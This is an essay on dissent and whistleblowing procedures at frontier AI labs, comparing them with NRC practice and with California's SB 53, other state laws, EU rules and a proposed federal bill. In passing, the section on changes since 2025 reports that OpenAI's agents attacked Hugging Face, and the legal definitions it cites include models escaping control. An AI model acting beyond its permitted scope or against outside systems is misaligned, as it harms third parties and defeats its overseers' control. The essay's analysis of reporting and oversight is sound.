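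Managers may not know whether their employees are afraid to speak openly, because frightened employees are unlikely to tell the manager who frightens them. Keeping an anonymous form is the safer choice, because a lab that removes one its employees need may never hear about a dangerous model, while an unneeded form only takes some time to handle a few reports.

An anonymous reporting form is useful only if someone independent reads it. One man told Detert and Burris that he wouldn't even take a problem to an ombudsperson, and asked, "Who pays his salary?" In a lab with a bad culture, the executives who frighten employees may also control the office that receives reports.

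The Trusted Professional's *Why Workers Don't Speak Up, Even When Invited* summarizes Detert and Burris's advice that leaders ask for feedback often and casually, be open about the process, and reduce signs of their own power, for instance by meeting employees in the employees' own workspaces. A lab can follow this advice and also run an anonymous channel.

### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

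*The Courage to Be Candid*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports Detert's later finding that the more courage people think an act at work requires, the less often it happens. A lab can try to make objecting a normal part of the job, so that it requires less courage. The NRC has worked on this for decades. Its engineers, like those at an AI lab, often disagree about whether the evidence of safety is good enough.

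The NRC has two formal procedures for this. An employee who helps write or review a document can file a "non-concurrence" before it becomes final. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out how a differing professional opinion works:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor or with the managers responsible for the position. Most disagreements should end here.
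2. If this fails, the employee fills in a form explaining the agency's position, their own view, how much it matters for safety and what could happen if the agency ignores it. They can also suggest reviewers.
3. A program manager checks that the issue qualifies, and may bring the employee and the decision-maker together to try to settle it quickly.
4. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. One comes from the employee's list if there is one, and no member should have authority over the employee. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee, and should not consider the employee's motives or qualifications.
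5. A senior official makes the decision and explains it in writing. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations.

The employee can work on the case during office hours, but has to keep carrying out the agency's decision during and after it. The directive also allows confidential filing, in which a manager submits the opinion and passes messages to and from the author. It doesn't cover anonymous opinions, which may go to other offices instead.

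An AI lab should change the fifth step. The deciding official normally heads the office that produced the disputed document, so they may have to admit that their own office was wrong. If the head of model releases decided whether the engineer's objection was valid, the procedure would have the same weakness as the emails to OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face attack.

### Speed and seriousness

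The NRC's procedure has been far too slow for a model release. The 2023 directive set targets of 135 business days, or about six months, for a decision and another 77 for an appeal. The agency did not always meet even these targets.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target review time to 11–21 business days for differing professional opinions, and from 59 business days to 11–15 for non-concurrences. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that reviewers will now work on nothing else until they finish, instead of fitting a case around their normal duties. The agency will also rank issues by safety importance and spend more effort on the serious ones. It had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days.

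Congress and the White House had pressed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to work faster, and some of its former leaders agreed that handling dissent took too many resources. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a workshop of former NRC officials, most of them commissioners or senior managers. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster licensing of new reactors, organized the workshop. Participants still considered the dissent processes critical to the agency's safety culture, but wanted the effort spent on each case to match its importance for safety.

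That is sensible, but the disagreement is often about how much an issue matters. If a manager can label the missing bioweapons tests "low significance", the engineer's objection will get the quick review meant for trivial ones. Someone outside the release team should assign the label, and the engineer should be able to challenge it. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, says that faster reviews will be just as thorough, but two pilot cases are too few to show this.

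Even 7.5 business days is too long if the release is two days away. A lab would need to be able to postpone the release while someone checks a serious objection, or to answer simple factual questions within hours. Comparing a test plan with its logs, for example, shouldn't require a three-person panel.

### What happened to people who dissented

NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, concludes that changes in how often staff use the procedures don't show whether they work.

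Surveys of all staff are more informative. In 2015, about 62% of NRC employees said they were willing to use the formal procedures and about 15% said they were not, according to a study of reprisals in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Of the unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. About one employee in eight was therefore unwilling to use the procedures at least partly because of fear, and others were unsure. A lab with similar results would need an anonymous channel for these people even if it had a well-developed procedure for open dissent.

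People who had filed objections described worse experiences. The NRC surveyed employees who had used the non-concurrence process up to 2013. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that 75% of those who answered said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought the agency had passed them over for promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

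These figures cover only a small number of people, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. The figures on differing professional opinions are even easier to misread. Lochbaum (2018) obtained results that the agency had blacked out and reported them in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. In the later of two surveys, 100% of respondents said that filing such an opinion had harmed them, but Lochbaum acknowledges that this could have been one person. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety.

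The reported harm also doesn't prove retaliation. The NRC's inspector general reviewed employees who had complained of lower ratings and found that several had scores that fell in the period right after they filed a non-concurrence, but couldn't establish that the filing was the reason. An agency spokesman pointed out that the head of its risk analysis division had filed an objection and kept the job. But a division head has more protection than a junior engineer, and keeping a job doesn't rule out the exclusion that others described.

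Across the NRC, the share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, although most or all of the rise came before 2009. The NRC introduced non-concurrences and revised its other procedure during those years, but much else changed too, so the procedures may explain only part of the improvement. In 2015, 20% of employees still said they had heard of someone suffering a negative reaction to dissent within the past year.

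A lab that adopts a dissent procedure should also track what happens to the people who use it. Someone outside their management chain could compare their ratings, bonuses and project assignments before and after they object, and review any sharp drop before it takes effect. With only a handful of objections a year, the reviewer would learn more from reading each person's file than from calculating an average.

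### A recorded objection before release

The non-concurrence is the more useful procedure for an AI lab to copy, because it applies before a decision becomes final. An NRC training slide explains that any employee with a role in creating or reviewing a document can file one. A lab could ask each person who worked on a safety test to answer three questions before the release meeting:

1. Did the team complete every test in the plan?
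2. If not, which tests did it drop, and who agreed to this?
3. Do you object to releasing the model on the present evidence, and why?

All six people who know about the missing tests would now have to answer a direct question. None of them could assume a colleague had already spoken, and the engineer wouldn't have to interrupt a meeting to raise the problem. To keep quiet about it, someone would have to give a false answer, which most people probably find harder than saying nothing. Each person should answer without seeing the others' replies, so that a senior colleague's "yes" doesn't influence the rest.

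The engineer's colleague can use the third question to object that the plan itself was too short. The people deciding whether to release the model should have to read the objection first, but it shouldn't automatically stop the release, since one person could then block any model. For the missing tests, a lab could set a stricter rule and forbid release until the team runs them or an independent official approves the omission in writing.

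An objection that reaches the decision-makers may still fail. In a paper on changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the agency's commissioners that someone had filed a non-concurrence about how inspectors would screen their findings. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) records that the commissioners approved new screening criteria in March, apparently from the same proposal. The objector may have been wrong, and the procedure worked because the commissioners knew about the disagreement. Columbia's mission managers, by contrast, heard an oral summary that left out most of the engineers' doubts.

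### Making managers answer in writing

A duty to reply in writing makes it harder for a manager to thank an engineer for an objection and then do nothing. At the US Food and Drug Administration's center for evaluating drugs, a decision-maker who goes against the recommendation in a dispute has to write a memo explaining why, according to Harrison. The center's survey results also improved after it made differing opinions more visible to staff, though Harrison doesn't say by how much or rule out other causes.

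A useful reply to the engineer would cover which tests the team had dropped, what the remaining evidence showed, why the manager thought it was enough, and what would change the decision. A reply such as "We have considered your concern and are comfortable proceeding" would not meet that standard. The NRC requires enough detail for an independent reader to understand the decision, and a lab could use the same rule.

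Writing a reply to an objection may change a manager's mind, since an argument that sounds reasonable in a hurried conversation can look weak on paper. The reply also shows employees that someone considered the objection, which matters to those who stay silent because they expect nothing to change.

Written objections and replies can help outsiders too. In September 2026, two members of Congress asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its current overhaul of nuclear rules, and for management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). These records would let them look for warnings that the agency overruled. A lab's board or an outside evaluator could ask for the same records after every major release.

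Managers who expect outsiders to read their replies may write cautiously or encourage staff to raise doubts only in conversation. The lab could make this harder by requiring the three questions for every release, so that any missing record would be a warning sign.

### Who can afford to speak at an AI lab

Leading AI researchers have more bargaining power than most employees, which helps explain why some at OpenAI and Anthropic have criticized their employers publicly. A lab that dismisses one of them may also lose several of that researcher's colleagues.

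Unvested equity can discourage employees from speaking openly. Labs often pay partly in shares that vest over several years, and employees who leave or lose their jobs usually forfeit the unvested shares. Suppose two employees each have $1 million in unvested shares and think that objecting to a release carries a 5% risk of dismissal. One is a famous researcher who expects another lab to replace 90% of any lost shares, so the expected loss is 5% of $100,000, or $5,000. The other is a junior engineer without another offer, whose expected loss is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000, which is ten times as much.

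The loss also grows with the company's value. If the share price triples, the engineer's expected loss rises to $150,000, even though the risk of dismissal hasn't changed. Staff may therefore lose the most by speaking up when the lab is growing fastest, which may also be when it is under the most pressure to release new models.

Owning shares in a lab can discourage employees from reporting safety concerns, even if they trust the lab not to retaliate. They may lose money when a release is late, which gives them a reason to believe that three days of testing were enough. Anonymity can't help with this, because the delay would lower the value of their shares no matter who reported the problem.

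When a lab dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety concern, it could let their shares keep vesting until an independent person has reviewed the case. This could reduce the fear of dismissal. Some employees who expect to be dismissed might raise a weak concern to protect themselves, so the reviewer would need the power to stop the vesting. The policy would still cost the lab little compared with releasing a dangerous model.

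Secrecy rules also make it harder to speak openly. Labs have good security reasons to limit who may know about unreleased models, but these limits may prevent the engineer from asking a biologist on another team whether the missing tests mattered. Employees who are unsure what they may discuss, and who have seen OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers over how they handled information, may decide to say nothing. A lab should name several people, at least one of them outside the release team, with whom any employee may discuss any safety concern in full detail. Security staff should approve the list in advance so that employees don't have to ask permission when they have a concern.

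Contractors, such as people who label data or test models for an outside firm, usually have the least protection. They may have no shares to lose, but a lab can end their work without formally dismissing anyone. Even the NRC gives contractors fewer rights than employees, since contractors can file a differing professional opinion but can't appeal the decision.

The US Department of Energy generally requires the contractors that run its facilities to let workers raise safety concerns without fear. But GAO (2016), the US government's audit office, reported that one subcontractor lost its work after raising safety concerns, and that in other cases the department did little or nothing when workers who had spoken up were intimidated. GAO warned that the department's reluctance to hold contractors accountable could reduce workers' confidence in the reporting system.

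The nuclear industry at least has a regulator that looks for this kind of fear. The NRC (2026) told the nuclear company Holtec that an inspection had found a "chilled work environment", its term for a workplace where several people or groups believe that the company discourages concerns or punishes those who raise them. A lab could ask an outside evaluator to do similar inspections and interview contractors as well. It could also write into its agreements with contractors' employers that contractors have the right to report directly to the lab, and that an employer must explain in writing why it removed anyone who had recently done so.

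## What the law requires and what the labs have set up

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to let some of their employees report catastrophic risks anonymously. Illinois and Connecticut will require much the same from January 1, 2027. But an employee who knows that a lab skipped a risk test may have strong legal protection or none, depending on their job, their employer, and whether the lab's published safety policy called for the test.

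### Which labs California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the enacted text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

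The law bans all frontier developers from retaliating, but it requires only large ones to run an anonymous reporting process. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to qualify as a large developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Labs seldom disclose how much computing power they use, so others probably qualified even then, and other leading labs very likely do now.

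### What the anonymous process has to do

SB 53 asks for a "reasonable internal process" and leaves most of the design to the lab. It does set a few requirements:

- A "covered employee" can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the transparency rules in SB 53.
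- The lab has to update the reporter every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken.
- At least once a quarter, the lab has to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

To send monthly updates to an anonymous reporter, a lab in practice needs a two-way system, such as an outside mailbox with a case number and password. If a covered employee files a safety concern with OpenAI through this process, the company must send them monthly updates even though it doesn't call its review an investigation.

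A lab could meet these deadlines and still send its first update about a skipped test four weeks after the model's release. The deadlines are minimum requirements, though, so a lab may alert a director the same evening.

The rule about accused officers keeps a report from an officer only if the report names them. Suppose the head of model releases, who is an officer, ordered the bioweapons tests to stop. If the report says only that the tests stopped, the lab would have to show it to that officer. Naming the officer would prevent this, but it may reveal that the reporter knew who gave the order.

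"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning. It is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

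The Institute for Law & AI worries that employees will stay silent because they can't tell whether a risk is large enough. It points out that a danger of 49 deaths would fall below the legal threshold, and that a cyberattack directed by a human would not count, however large. Few engineers could predict whether an untested model would cause more or fewer than 50 deaths, since few could estimate the number even to within a factor of ten.

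### Good faith gets a report in, but does not protect its author

An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous process, but to have a legal claim if the lab retaliates, they need "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. This higher standard applies whether they told their manager or the state's Attorney General.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, an employee can sincerely report a worry through the anonymous process, as the law intends, and still have too little evidence for a claim under SB 53 if the lab identifies and punishes them. This gap matters most for the half-formed doubts that a lab should want to hear early. A lab can close it in its own policy by promising not to punish anyone for a report made in good faith.

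The choice of recipient matters too. SB 53 protects covered employees who go to:

- the state Attorney General
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over them
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Journalists, outside evaluators and foreign regulators are not on the list. Even a compliance officer might not qualify if they have no authority over the person reporting and no responsibility for the risks in question. A court might well interpret the law more generously for a channel that the law itself requires, but a lab could remove the doubt by making whoever reads the reports formally responsible for those risks.

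If a retaliation case reaches court, the employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in how the lab treated them. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. When deciding whether to order temporary relief during the case, the court has to consider whether the lab's conduct would deter other employees from reporting. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

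The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while a lab that breaks its own safety framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than eleven minutes. The possibility of losing a lawsuit probably deters retaliation more than the fine does.

To win a retaliation case, anonymous reporters also have to give up their anonymity, because they have to convince a court that they wrote the report and that the lab knew or suspected it. They should therefore keep the case number and password, which may later be their only proof that they wrote the report.

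### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and model theft that causes damage. The definition could be read to cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risk, or to include everyone in information security as well, since they help prevent theft. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but that the question may end up in court.

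Earlier drafts would have let any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer qualify for whistleblower protections, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. Legislators narrowed that language between September 2 and 5, 2025, less than a month before the governor signed the bill. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. This excluded many people, since contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

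Employees outside the covered group are still protected by California's general whistleblower law, which applies to any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 made some safety failures violations of law, which brings reports of them under this protection. For instance, a large developer now has to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so any employee can report a breach under the general law. But neither law protects employees outside the covered group who report something they think is dangerous but legal.

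The law is less clear about who can use the anonymous process. Its text only requires labs to open the process to covered employees, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks all employees can most likely use it to report violations. A lab would gain little by excluding anyone, because it would have to ask anonymous reporters about their jobs to check eligibility, and the answers would help identify them.

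Labs also have to tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges. This could help people who are afraid to ask, because it informs everyone without showing who is interested. By contrast, one former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took a training course on internal whistleblowing, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

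### Changes since 2025, and the other states

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which did not trigger any duty to disclose the attack. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable in itself only if someone dies or is injured.

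That request concerned what companies must monitor, and would not have let more employees report. There is no sign that California changed SB 53's whistleblower rules in its 2026 session either. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights laws on other subjects, such as data brokers, children's safety and independent audits of AI.

Illinois has followed California most closely. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents both as an advance on California. A Senate amendment to the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, copies California's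 wording almost exactly. It adds the state agency that administers the law to the list of recipients to whom disclosures are protected, but leaves out California's rules on proof, legal fees and temporary relief.

The main new requirement in the Illinois law is an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance, starting in 2028. If the audit covers the anonymous reporting process, an auditor could submit a test report and measure how long the lab takes to answer.

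Connecticut's law is weaker. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) gives large developers until January 1, 2027 to open an anonymous reporting process, and requires them to give reporters "reasonable" updates instead of monthly ones. The process must accept reports of catastrophic danger, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk omits models that escape control. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

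New York, by contrast, amended its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2026 and removed a section that protected employees, including contractors and subcontractors, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state's general whistleblower law still applies. It covers contractors and reports of danger to the public, so contractors at a New York lab may have better protection than those in California, even without a whistleblower law written for AI.

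### What European law adds

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects far more people than SB 53. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of the report. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to reports of violations of the act.

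The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also report straight to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities do not act or if the danger is imminent. But each member state decides whether companies have to accept anonymous reports. If a company later identifies someone who reported anonymously, the directive protects them on the same terms as someone who gave their name. California's law requires anonymous channels, but only a few people can use them, while the directive lets a wide range of people report.

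The directive covers breaches of EU law, so it does not protect every report of a dangerous but legal decision. However, its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so cutting a ten-day bioweapons test to three days could well be a breach. To be protected, an employee who reported the cut would need reasonable grounds to believe that it was a breach.

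In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches directly to it. People can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The tool is closer to what the signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted than any internal hotline, because the lab never handles the report and the recipient has some technical expertise.

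Someone in San Francisco can also send a report to the EU's AI Office. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that American insiders might prefer to do so if no American office has comparable expertise, though California's Attorney General has said it is hiring an AI expert. SB 53 would not protect an employee for contacting the AI Office, because it is neither a federal authority nor the state Attorney General. An American who uses the AI Office's reporting tool therefore has to rely mainly on staying anonymous, which is hard if, for example, the report concerns a test that only six people knew about. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU and depend on British law for protection.

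### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors across the United States. In July, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) compared the bill with established whistleblower laws in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They work with AIWI and want Congress to pass the bill.

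The bill would cover disclosures of violations of federal law connected with AI and of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Employees could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and a lab could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away.

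Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the lab had handled it badly. If the lab had held a meeting about the missing tests, its lawyers could call that an appropriate response. This is a serious flaw because an employee usually has to decide whether to speak before knowing how the lab will respond.

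The bill also doesn't cover violations of state law, although the states have written most of America's rules on frontier AI. A breach of SB 53 would therefore be covered only if it also created a danger that met the federal test. Courts have disagreed about whether remedies for retaliation extend to unvested shares, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include them explicitly. An engineer with a salary of $300,000 and $1 million in unvested shares who spent six months out of work would get $300,000 in double back pay, less than a third of the lost equity. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to protect visas, since an employee on a visa who loses a job may have to leave the country.

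The bill would protect people who report but would not require labs to provide an anonymous channel. It would help most where state law now offers no protection, especially for former employees and contractors.

### Three people who know about the same skipped test

Suppose the lab that cut its bioweapons tests short is a large developer in California. Three people know about it: a safety researcher on the team, an engineer who maintains the computing cluster and saw the test jobs end early, and an evaluator employed by an outside organization that was helping with the tests. The table shows roughly what position each of them is in. The European column shows their position if they worked in the EU.

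| | SB 53, if the lab's framework required the full test | SB 53, if it did not | EU directive | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected, with a right to report anonymously | Protected only with reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger | Protected if the lab may have breached the AI Act | Protected if the danger is substantial and the lab responded badly |
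| Cluster engineer | Protected by general California law; right to the anonymous process unclear | Probably unprotected | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |
| Outside evaluator | Unprotected | Unprotected | Probably the same as the researcher | Probably unprotected |

The researcher has the strongest case if the lab's published framework included the test. The missing days of testing then violate the framework, and the researcher can use the logs to prove it. Otherwise the researcher has to argue that the model is dangerous, and an unfinished test is poor evidence of that because it shows only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

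A lab has some control over what its employees can safely report, because SB 53 requires its framework to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks but doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A lab that promises "ten days of testing by biologists" in its framework breaks the law if it stops after three days, but an employee will struggle to show a violation if the framework promises only "appropriate testing". A lab can also change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so a manager might claim that the missing test was no longer required.

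The false summary for senior management is another possible violation. SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false statements about how it follows its framework, and requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. If the published summary repeats the claim that the tests were complete, it is false. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so executives who trusted the internal summary could use that defense, but not after someone has told them about the logs. An early report, even an anonymous one, thus gives executives a legal reason of their own to correct the record.

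The cluster engineer's legal protection depends almost entirely on the lab's framework. General California law protects a report of a violation, but the engineer may never have read the framework and could easily misjudge whether something violates it. The lab could help by giving every employee the same protection as the safety team, which SB 53 allows.

The evaluator is the least protected, though they may understand the missing tests better than anyone. A contractor who works full-time for one lab for years might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but an evaluator on another organization's payroll has little chance. Gitau and colleagues explain that the federal bill also leaves out such evaluators, because they are neither the lab's employees nor its independent contractors. They propose covering anyone to whom a lab gives access to a non-public AI system under a written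 agreement. That would fix the problem, because protection would depend on what a person can see rather than who pays them.

These laws do little for the colleague who thinks even ten days was too short. SB 53 may apply if the colleague is on the safety team and has good evidence that the model could help build a weapon. The laws leave ordinary professional doubts to the lab's own policy.

### What the labs have set up

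AIWI rates six AI companies on how open they are about their reporting systems, and campaigns for them to publish more. In its undated ratings, only OpenAI had made its full policy public. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had disclosed only that a policy existed. None of the six had published figures on results. AIWI cites an edition of the AI Safety Index in which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not published their policies.

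Both groups want the labs to change, but their views matter less here than in a rating of quality, because it is easy to check whether a policy is on a website. The ratings can go out of date within a day, so anyone relying on them should check the company's website.

The table combines these ratings with what OpenAI and Anthropic have said about their own channels. "Not public" means that people outside the company can't tell from a published policy.

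| Lab | Full policy public? | Takes safety concerns that break no law? | Who receives reports? | Anonymous reports? | Figures on use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, as a separate category | Its compliance team | Yes | None |
| Anthropic | No | Yes, in a general forum | Not public | Yes, for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | None |
| Google DeepMind | No | Not public | Not public | At least for accounting complaints | None |
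| Meta | No | Not public | Not public | At least for accounting complaints | None |
| xAI | No | Not public | Not public | Not public | None |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | At least for accounting complaints | Not rated |

The entries on accounting complaints follow from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which applies to Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company because their shares trade on US exchanges. SB 53 also requires any company in the table that counts as a large frontier developer to accept anonymous reports from its covered employees. The table is therefore a better guide to how much an employee can learn about an anonymous channel before using it than to whether one exists.

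OpenAI's policy is the easiest to judge because it is public. It covers more than SB 53 because a safety concern does not have to involve 50 deaths or a violation. Its main weakness is that reports go to the company's own compliance team. SB 53 partly offsets this by sending covered employees' reports to the board every quarter, but the compliance team can have a report for up to three months before the board sees it.

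Anthropic is very likely a large frontier developer under SB 53. If so, its anonymous channel is narrower than the law requires, because SB 53 also entitles covered employees to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no policy. Anthropic may accept such reports through the same channel or another one, and it could settle the question by publishing its instructions to staff. A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy violates SB 53 only if the framework Anthropic publishes under the law contains the same commitment.

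Former employees and contractors have no right under SB 53 to use a lab's anonymous process, so their access depends on what each company allows. At Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, they can't look this up in a published policy, and they may have lost access to the internal website that explains it. A former employee who wants to report a dangerous shortcut would have to ask the company how, which could reveal their identity.

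AIWI acknowledges that a private policy can be good and a published one bad, and says that it rates only openness. It also mentions a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' reporting systems that placed Google among the bottom three. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AI labs could evidently do the same without revealing trade secrets, although a lab with two safety reports a year would have to be careful not to expose the people who made them.

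The first official American figures should come from California. Starting January 1, 2027, its Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The summary will not include reports that employees made only inside their labs.

### Speaking to evaluators inside the lab

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host in autumn 2026 could give employees a useful new way to raise safety concerns. The evaluators understand bioweapons tests and are already on site, and employees can talk to them without filling in a form.

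Such a conversation may not be confidential or protected. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. A researcher who told an embedded evaluator about the missing tests would have less legal protection than one who told the manager responsible for dropping them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 also does not protect evaluation organizations from retaliation, even when they assist a government investigation, so a lab could respond to an unwelcome report by ending their access.

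Whether staff can speak in confidence depends on what the lab and the evaluator have agreed in writing. OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the reason was how he communicated with the evaluator METR, so a general statement that staff "may cooperate" with evaluators will reassure few people. A useful agreement would let any employee or contractor discuss any safety concern with the evaluators, including details of unreleased models, without telling a manager. It would bar the evaluators from passing on names, and bar the lab from asking for them or searching message logs to find out who talked. It would also state the exceptions, such as a court order.

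The lab could also appoint the evaluator to receive reports on its behalf. The EU directive allows an outside party to run a company's internal channel, so telling the evaluator would count as reporting to the company. California's requirement of a "reasonable internal process" may allow the same arrangement, though no court has decided this. But an evaluator who handles complaints for the lab may find it harder to criticize how the lab handles them.

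Even if a conversation is well protected, the evaluator can expose the person who spoke by writing in the findings that "a member of staff" described the missing tests. The evaluator can avoid this by confirming the gap in the test logs and citing only those.

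## Handling a report and checking that the system works

Records can often confirm a safety concern without anyone learning who raised it, if the lab has already decided who may open the case and what they may look at. Suppose a lab with 3,000 staff plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday evening, someone at the lab sends one sentence through an outside mailbox: "The biology risk test was run on an earlier version of the model." This example is invented, but insiders made much the same allegation about OpenAI in 2025.

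The usual reference for handling such a report is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021). It divides the work into receiving, assessing and addressing a report, then concluding the case. Like Transparency International's guide, it defines wrongdoing to include anything that can cause harm, so a test on the wrong version counts whether or not a rule required the right one. The standard is voluntary advice for every kind of organization. An AI lab has to add the technical parts and set much shorter deadlines.

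### Who opens the report

The mailbox company forwards the report to two people on call at the lab: a case officer, who runs the case and writes to the report's author, and an engineer, who can tell that evening whether the claim would matter if it were true. Terracol's guide for Transparency International recommends limiting an outside provider mainly to receiving and acknowledging reports, because the organization remains responsible for acting on them. If nobody at the lab reads the company's message until Wednesday, most of the time available to act will have passed.

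The report names nobody as being at fault, which makes it harder to keep people with a conflict of interest from handling it. So the lab should draw up a conflict list for every release before any report arrives. The list would include everyone who planned, ran or approved the tests, wrote the summary of results, or is responsible for the release date, and none of them could open a report about that release. If the chief executive is on the list, the case officer goes to a director instead. Britain's financial regulator already requires firms to make one manager or director responsible for the independence of their whistleblowing system, according to PRI, an investor network.

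In 2016, board members at Barclays received an anonymous letter about a senior employee whom the bank had recently hired. The chief executive, Jes Staley, thought the letter was an unfair personal attack and asked the bank's information security department to find out who wrote it. PRI reports that regulators censured Staley and the bank, and that the penalties included a $15 million fine in New York. A lab should give its security staff written instructions to refuse any such request, whoever makes it, and to report it to a named director.

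### Checking the claim without the author

Terracol recommends writing terms of reference for each investigation, setting out its scope, methods and required skills. For this report, the terms would contain two questions, which different people would need to answer.

The first question is whether the lab tested the version it plans to release. Any engineer who can read the records can answer this. A lab can identify a version by its hash, a short code computed from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Changing even one weight changes the hash. The engineer compares the hash in the test log with the hash of the model awaiting release. A label such as "final-v3" is weaker evidence, because someone may have copied it into the log from the test plan.

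If the versions differ, someone has to judge whether the difference matters. A correction to how the model writes dates probably doesn't affect its answers about viruses, but three more weeks of training on scientific papers might. Judging this takes a specialist in biology testing, and at many labs every such specialist may be on the conflict list. The lab would then need an outside expert, whose contract and access it should have arranged months before, since it can't arrange them by Thursday.

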